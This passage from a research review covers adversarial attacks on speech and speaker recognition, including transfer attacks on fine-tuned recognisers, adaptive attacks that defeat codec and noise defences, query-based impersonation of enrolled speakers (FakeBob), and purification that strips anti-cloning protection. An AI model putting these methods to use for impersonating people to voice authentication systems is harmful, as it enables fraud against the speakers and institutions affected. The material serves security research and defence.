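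Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognisers to remain resistant to transferred targeted attacks, because accurate transcription needs long outputs and large vocabularies. Later the same year, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that such attacks did transfer to recognisers such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech. They concluded from their experiments that this self-supervised training was the main cause.

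Untargeted attacks need much less agreement between models. Cisse and colleagues played a few of their altered clips to a commercial transcription app, which made many errors, but they gave no success rate. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured how well untargeted attacks transfer from a public recogniser to a private version that an organisation has trained further on its own data, a common commercial arrangement. They computed perturbations on the public model alone, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. The private models' word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over three languages and four recognisers, including two versions of Whisper. Keeping the final weights secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker knows which public model they came from.

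### Compression, noise and codecs as defences

An obvious defence is to compress the recording before transcribing it, which should remove sounds that people cannot hear. Schönherr and her co-authors applied MP3 compression to finished adversarial examples, without adapting the attack. The compression garbled the attacker's text but did not restore the original. Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack by computing gradients as if compression left the sound unchanged. The attack then worked through MP3 compression, but the perturbation was about 15 dB louder and so easier to hear. By averaging over random noise, they also got past a defence that adds noise at −30 dB, with a perturbation about 10 dB louder.

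Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing on a small Whisper model. Under PGD at 35 dB, moderate noise reduced the word error rate from 90.3% to 35.6%, but it raised the rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. They do not say whether the attack averaged over the defence's noise, so an adaptive attack might do more damage.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan examined neural codecs, which are networks that compress sound, in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (March 2026). An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and the codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each further codebook approximates the error left by the previous ones. Using few codebooks discards a lot of detail, including detail in the speech, but adding more also preserves more of the perturbation.

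The researchers first used PGD on the recogniser alone and applied the codec afterwards. They then tried an adaptive attack with the same stand-in gradient that Carlini and Wagner had used for MP3. The table gives word error rates for a small Whisper model. The budgets are scaled so that the recording's peak is 1.

| Defence | Non-adaptive PGD, ε = 0.001 | First adaptive attack, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
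| None | 38.5% | not applicable |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus, another conventional codec | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, six codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, six codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% |

Gradient masking may explain why the neural codecs seem to resist the adaptive attack almost completely. That attack took the codec into account and had five times the budget, yet it did less damage than one that ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues found that the adaptive attack had hardly raised the loss.

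Their second adaptive attack used a weighted average of all the codebook entries instead of the nearest entry. An entry at squared distance D from the value being encoded gets a weight proportional to e^(−D/τ). Suppose that value is 0.4 and the codebook contains 0 and 1. The real codec outputs 0, and a small change to the input does not change that. With τ = 1 the average is 0.45, and it changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker gets a useful gradient. The attack gradually lowered τ to 0.1, where the average is 0.12, closer to the real output. The researchers always used the unmodified codec for the final test.

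This attack caused far more errors than the first adaptive attack. An intermediate number of codebooks had seemed best under non-adaptive PGD, but that advantage largely disappeared under this attack. Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for τ with every codec and tested only untargeted attacks, so a better-tuned attack might cause even more errors.

### Adversarial training for private recognisers

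Nafez and colleagues tried to stop attacks from transferring by changing how the private model was trained. Ordinary adversarial training, using perturbations computed from the private model itself, reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. Training mainly against the perturbations that the expected attacker would use worked better. Half of the training perturbations came from the public model, and the other half from a mixture of the two models' gradients. They also penalised the private model when its internal representation of an attacked recording moved away from the public model's representation of the clean one. This lowered the error rate under attack to 27.8%. The error rate on clean speech was 18.9%, compared with 16.4% after ordinary training.

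They then tested an attacker who knows the defence and builds a substitute for the private model by applying the defence to the same public model with other data. For Polish and Portuguese, on three recognisers, perturbations computed on the substitute gave word error rates of 37% to 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for perturbations computed on the public model. Much of the protection therefore depends on the attacker not imitating the defence, although even this adaptive attack did far less damage than the original attack did to undefended models.

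## Attacks on speaker recognition

Unlike speech recognition, which transcribes what someone said, speaker recognition identifies who said it. Banks, phones and voice assistants use it to check identity. An attacker typically wants a recording that still sounds like the original speaker to a listener but is accepted by the system as somebody else.

### From a recording to a decision

Most current systems pass a recording through a neural network that returns a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Training brings recordings of the same person close together in this space and pushes different people apart. A user enrols by supplying a few recordings, and the system stores an embedding v that represents them. It then compares the embedding u of each new recording with v, usually by cosine similarity:

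cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖₂‖v‖₂)

The system accepts the recording if this score reaches a threshold τ. Lowering τ makes the system reject fewer genuine users but accept more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the proportion of genuine users rejected equals the proportion of impostors accepted.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks a recording against one claimed identity, from two kinds of identification. Closed-set identification names the enrolled speaker who scores highest, even if the voice belongs to a stranger. Open-set identification also picks the highest scorer, but rejects the recording if that score is below a threshold.

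Suppose Ana and Ben have enrolled, the threshold is 0.5, and a stranger's recording scores 0.42 for Ana and 0.31 for Ben. A closed-set system identifies the speaker as Ana because her score is higher. Both scores are below the threshold, so an open-set system rejects the recording, and a verifier rejects it whichever name the stranger claims. To pass as Ben, an attacker must raise Ben's score above Ana's in the closed-set system, raise it to at least 0.5 in the verifier, and do both in the open-set system.

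### A cone around the enrolled voice

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so the embeddings a verifier accepts form a cone around the enrolled embedding v. With a threshold of 0.5, the cone contains every direction within 60 degrees of v.

In a two-dimensional example, the enrolled voice has the embedding v = (1, 0) and the attacker's recording has u = (0.20, 0.98). Both have a length of about 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.20, which corresponds to an angle of 78.5 degrees, and the verifier rejects the recording. A perturbation that turns u by 18.5 degrees, to (0.50, 0.87), raises the similarity to 0.50, which is enough for the verifier to accept it. The attacker only has to reach the edge of the cone, not reproduce the enrolled embedding. With the network's weights, the attacker can compute the gradient of the cosine with respect to the sound wave and use it to find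 the perturbation, as in attacks on speech recognition.

Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so the cone is a tiny part of the space. In 200 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in ten billion lies within 60 degrees of v. Real voices are not spread evenly, so the system accepts ordinary impostors much more often than that. But an aimless change to a recording is still unlikely to turn its embedding towards one chosen person.

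### The gradient-sign attack on verification

*Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) showed that one gradient-sign step was enough to fool an early neural speaker verifier. The network averaged the enrolment embeddings, computed the cosine similarity between that average and the new recording's embedding, and turned it into a probability with a learned scale and offset, which together served as a threshold. The attack perturbed only the new recording.

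The verifiers were trained on two speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT. Some verifiers used the mel spectrum, which is the energy in a set of frequency bands, and others used MFCCs, a more compact description of the same spectrum.

| Collection and features | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Impostors accepted, clean | Impostors accepted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 85.5% | 37.5% | 1.5% | 69.8% |
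| YOHO, MFCC | 87.5% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 84.3% | 24.4% | 11.0% | 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.1% | 10.2% | 1.7% | 82.1% |

Accuracy fell below 50% because the attack also made the verifiers reject genuine speakers. The verifiers were weak even without the attack. If half of the test pairs were impostor pairs, the results on clean audio imply that the verifiers rejected between a fifth and a third of genuine speakers. Kreuk and his co-authors attributed this to limited training data.

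The attack also transferred between verifiers. Examples computed on a mel-spectrum verifier raised the share of impostors accepted by an MFCC verifier from 16% to 46% when both were trained on YOHO. When the two were also trained on different datasets, the share rose from 12% to 46%. Targeted attacks on speech recognisers rarely transferred in early tests, but transfer between verifiers requires much less agreement between the two networks because a verifier has only two possible outputs.

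Listeners heard an original, its adversarial version and then one of the two again. They correctly identified which one was repeated 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had rebuilt both versions from their features, so the comparison tested whether listeners could hear the perturbation, but not whether they could hear any distortion from the rebuilding.

### FakeBob and the unknown threshold

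Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, designed an attack called FakeBob for systems that return scores and decisions but keep their weights secret. It estimates gradients from queries and follows them with the iterated gradient-sign method. For open-set identification, it minimises

max( max(τ, maxᵢ≠ₜ Sᵢ(x)) − Sₜ(x), −κ )

where Sᵢ is the score of enrolled speaker i, t is the target and κ is a safety margin. This is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with the threshold added as one more rival to beat.

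The attacker does not know the threshold τ and must estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the search stops before the system accepts the recording, and if it is too high, the search wastes queries. FakeBob therefore raises the score of a rejected recording in stages until the system first accepts it, and uses that score, which is at or slightly above τ, as the estimate. In one test the true threshold was 1.45 and the estimate was 1.47. Across five thresholds on that system, the error was at most 0.03.

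The main tests used two systems built on statistical methods that predate neural embeddings, one on i-vectors and the other on Gaussian mixtures. The attacks could change each value in the audio by up to 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. In open-set identification, 99% of attacks on each system made it identify the chosen speaker, after an average of about 4,300 queries for the i-vector system and 1,900 for the Gaussian mixture system. A system with neural embeddings gave similar results. On the i-vector system, attacks took more than four times as many steps when the original and chosen speakers were of different genders.

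The thresholds were lenient enough that the systems accepted roughly one in ten ordinary impostors, but Chen and colleagues report that using equal-error thresholds made little difference. They also attacked a commercial verifier that returned scores, and all 100 attempts succeeded.

An attacker who can't see a system's scores has to rely on attacks that transfer from another system. Chen and colleagues allowed a perturbation 25 times larger for this. Every attack transferred between i-vector systems that differed in one setting. When the design or training data differed, the success rate was usually between a third and three-quarters, but it was only 5% from the i-vector system to the Gaussian-mixture one. Against a commercial identification service that hid its scores, 26% of attacks succeeded. The same company's verification service refused 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted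 one.

The larger perturbations always fooled the i-vector system when played through a loudspeaker up to 1 metre away in a quiet room. The success rate fell to 70% at 2 metres, 40% at 4 and 10% at 8, where the system also rejected 32% of genuine speech. Listeners heard noise in 85% of the recordings that worked through the air, compared with 11% of normal ones.

### Playback and detection

Wang, Lei and colleagues (*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, 2025) built a collection of 629,735 adversarial recordings, about 800 hours of sound, to study playback more systematically. They attacked four neural speaker verifiers with PGD, played the resulting audio through three loudspeakers in a soundproof studio, and recorded it on three phones.

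The attacks always fooled the verifier they were computed on when they were fed in as files. When they were played through loudspeakers, the average success rate across devices was unchanged for three verifiers but fell to 33.5% for RawNet. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that RawNet learns its features directly from the sound wave, while the other three start from MFCCs. When they trained a network to predict how a recording would sound after playback and included it in the attack, success on RawNet rose to 66.9%. The phones were only 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers, so these rates are little evidence of how well the attacks would work from across a room.

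Perturbations computed on one verifier fooled another 11% to 78% of the time without playback. Computing them on three verifiers at once raised the success rate against a fourth to between 67% and 89%.

Many detectors of adversarial speech purify the recording and check whether the verification score changes sharply. This works less well when the attacker computed the perturbation on a different verifier, because the score changes less. Wang and colleagues instead trained a detector only on genuine speech. It learns a sphere around the features of genuine recordings and flags any recording whose features fall outside it. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for a detector based on score changes.

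That rate is still too high for routine use. If one login attempt in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 126 false alarms for every attack it caught. The false-alarm rate was 2.6% for audiobooks but 19.9% for clips from online videos, even though the training data included unperturbed clips of both kinds. The attacks in the test targeted only the verifiers, so an attacker who also targeted the detector might evade it more often.

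### When an attack on the words changes the voice

An attack on transcription can also affect speaker recognition. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech output 16 chosen phrases, then checked whether two verifiers still recognised the original speaker. They set the verification threshold to accept only 0.1% of impostors.

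When the target was "yes" or "open the door", both verifiers recognised every speaker. When it was a 19-word sentence, one recognised 44% and the other 72%. Dar and colleagues attribute part of the drift to phonetics, and describe sounds such as "s" and "sh" as especially unstable. Their results are more clearly related to the length of the target and the loudness of the perturbation. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is full of such sounds, yet the verifiers recognised 99% and 100% of speakers. The longest targets also needed much louder perturbations, which the study did not compare with random noise of the same loudness.

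### Perturbing a codec's internal representation

The attacks so far search separately for each recording. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network to produce the perturbation in one pass. The network works on a neural codec's compressed version of the recording and alters the numbers to suit the target speaker before the codec turns them back into sound. During training, the main loss was

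1 − cos(u′, v)

where u′ is the altered recording's embedding and v is the target's. A second term required u′ to be closer to the target than to the original speaker by a set margin.

On ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verifier, 99.8% of targeted attacks succeeded, and each took 3.5 milliseconds once the network was trained. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded 82.6% of the time but took 66 seconds per attack, and PGD succeeded only 12.4% of the time. The PGD result probably reflects poor settings, since each step was as large as the whole perturbation budget. With steps a twentieth of the budget, Wang and colleagues' PGD attack always fooled the same type of verifier, though on different recordings.

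The codec attack limits the size of changes to the compressed numbers rather than to the sound wave, and the paper reports no measure of sound quality for it. Its success rate is therefore hard to compare with those of attacks that keep changes to the sound wave within a fixed limit. Training the attack also requires the verifier's weights, and the researchers left testing its transfer to other verifiers for future work.

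### Replayed, converted and cloned voices

An adversarial recording does not have to sound like the person it impersonates. Three other attacks are meant to sound like that person to both people and machines. A replay attack plays a real recording of the person. Voice conversion changes another speaker's recording into the person's voice and keeps the words, while text-to-speech cloning produces new sentences from text and a short sample of the person's voice.

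Kamel and colleagues consider cloning the more practical threat because it works without access to the verifier, whereas perturbations often fail when played through a loudspeaker. Cloning can also deceive people where there is no verifier. In 2024, fraudsters used cloned executives on a video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million. An attacker can add a perturbation to cloned speech so that it also gets past a detector of synthetic voices.

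### Perturbing one's own recordings

Voice-cloning systems also use speaker embeddings, so the same technique can protect a speaker from being cloned. Before publishing a recording, the speaker adds a perturbation that moves the recording's embedding away from their own voice, often towards someone else's. A cloning system that uses the recording should then produce the wrong voice. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) applies a similar idea to stop people from using published recordings to identify anonymised speakers.

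*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 cloning models and found that protective perturbations substantially reduced cloning quality. But a cloner can try to remove the perturbation before cloning the voice. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three protection methods against up to six cloning systems. The table shows how often a verifier accepted the cloned speech as the real speaker. AudioPure is an existing diffusion purifier. PhonePuRe, which *De-AntiFake* introduced, adds a second stage guided by the speech sounds in the recording.

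| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% | 65.6% | 72.3% |

Fan and colleagues also tested protection that took PhonePuRe into account, and a second verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones. However, one version of this test computed gradients as if purification left the sound unchanged, and the other included only the first stage of purification. Similar shortcuts made diffusion purifiers for images look stronger than they were, so better protection may be possible.

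*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) presents a newer method that keeps the perturbation within limits set by a model of hearing. It takes one to four seconds per recording, while AntiFake takes 38 to 58 at its standard setting. One verifier rejected at least 95% of the clones from three cloning systems, but only 66% from a fourth. For a commercial cloning service whose model Xu could not inspect, the rejection rate averaged 71.5%, compared with 81.8% for AntiFake, though Xu's recordings had much better predicted sound quality. Filtering and other simple processing left rejection rates above 90% on one of the systems, but Xu did not test diffusion purifiers.

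Protection is also at a disadvantage because the speaker has to choose the perturbation before publishing a recording, while a cloner can keep the recording and try every purifier that appears later.
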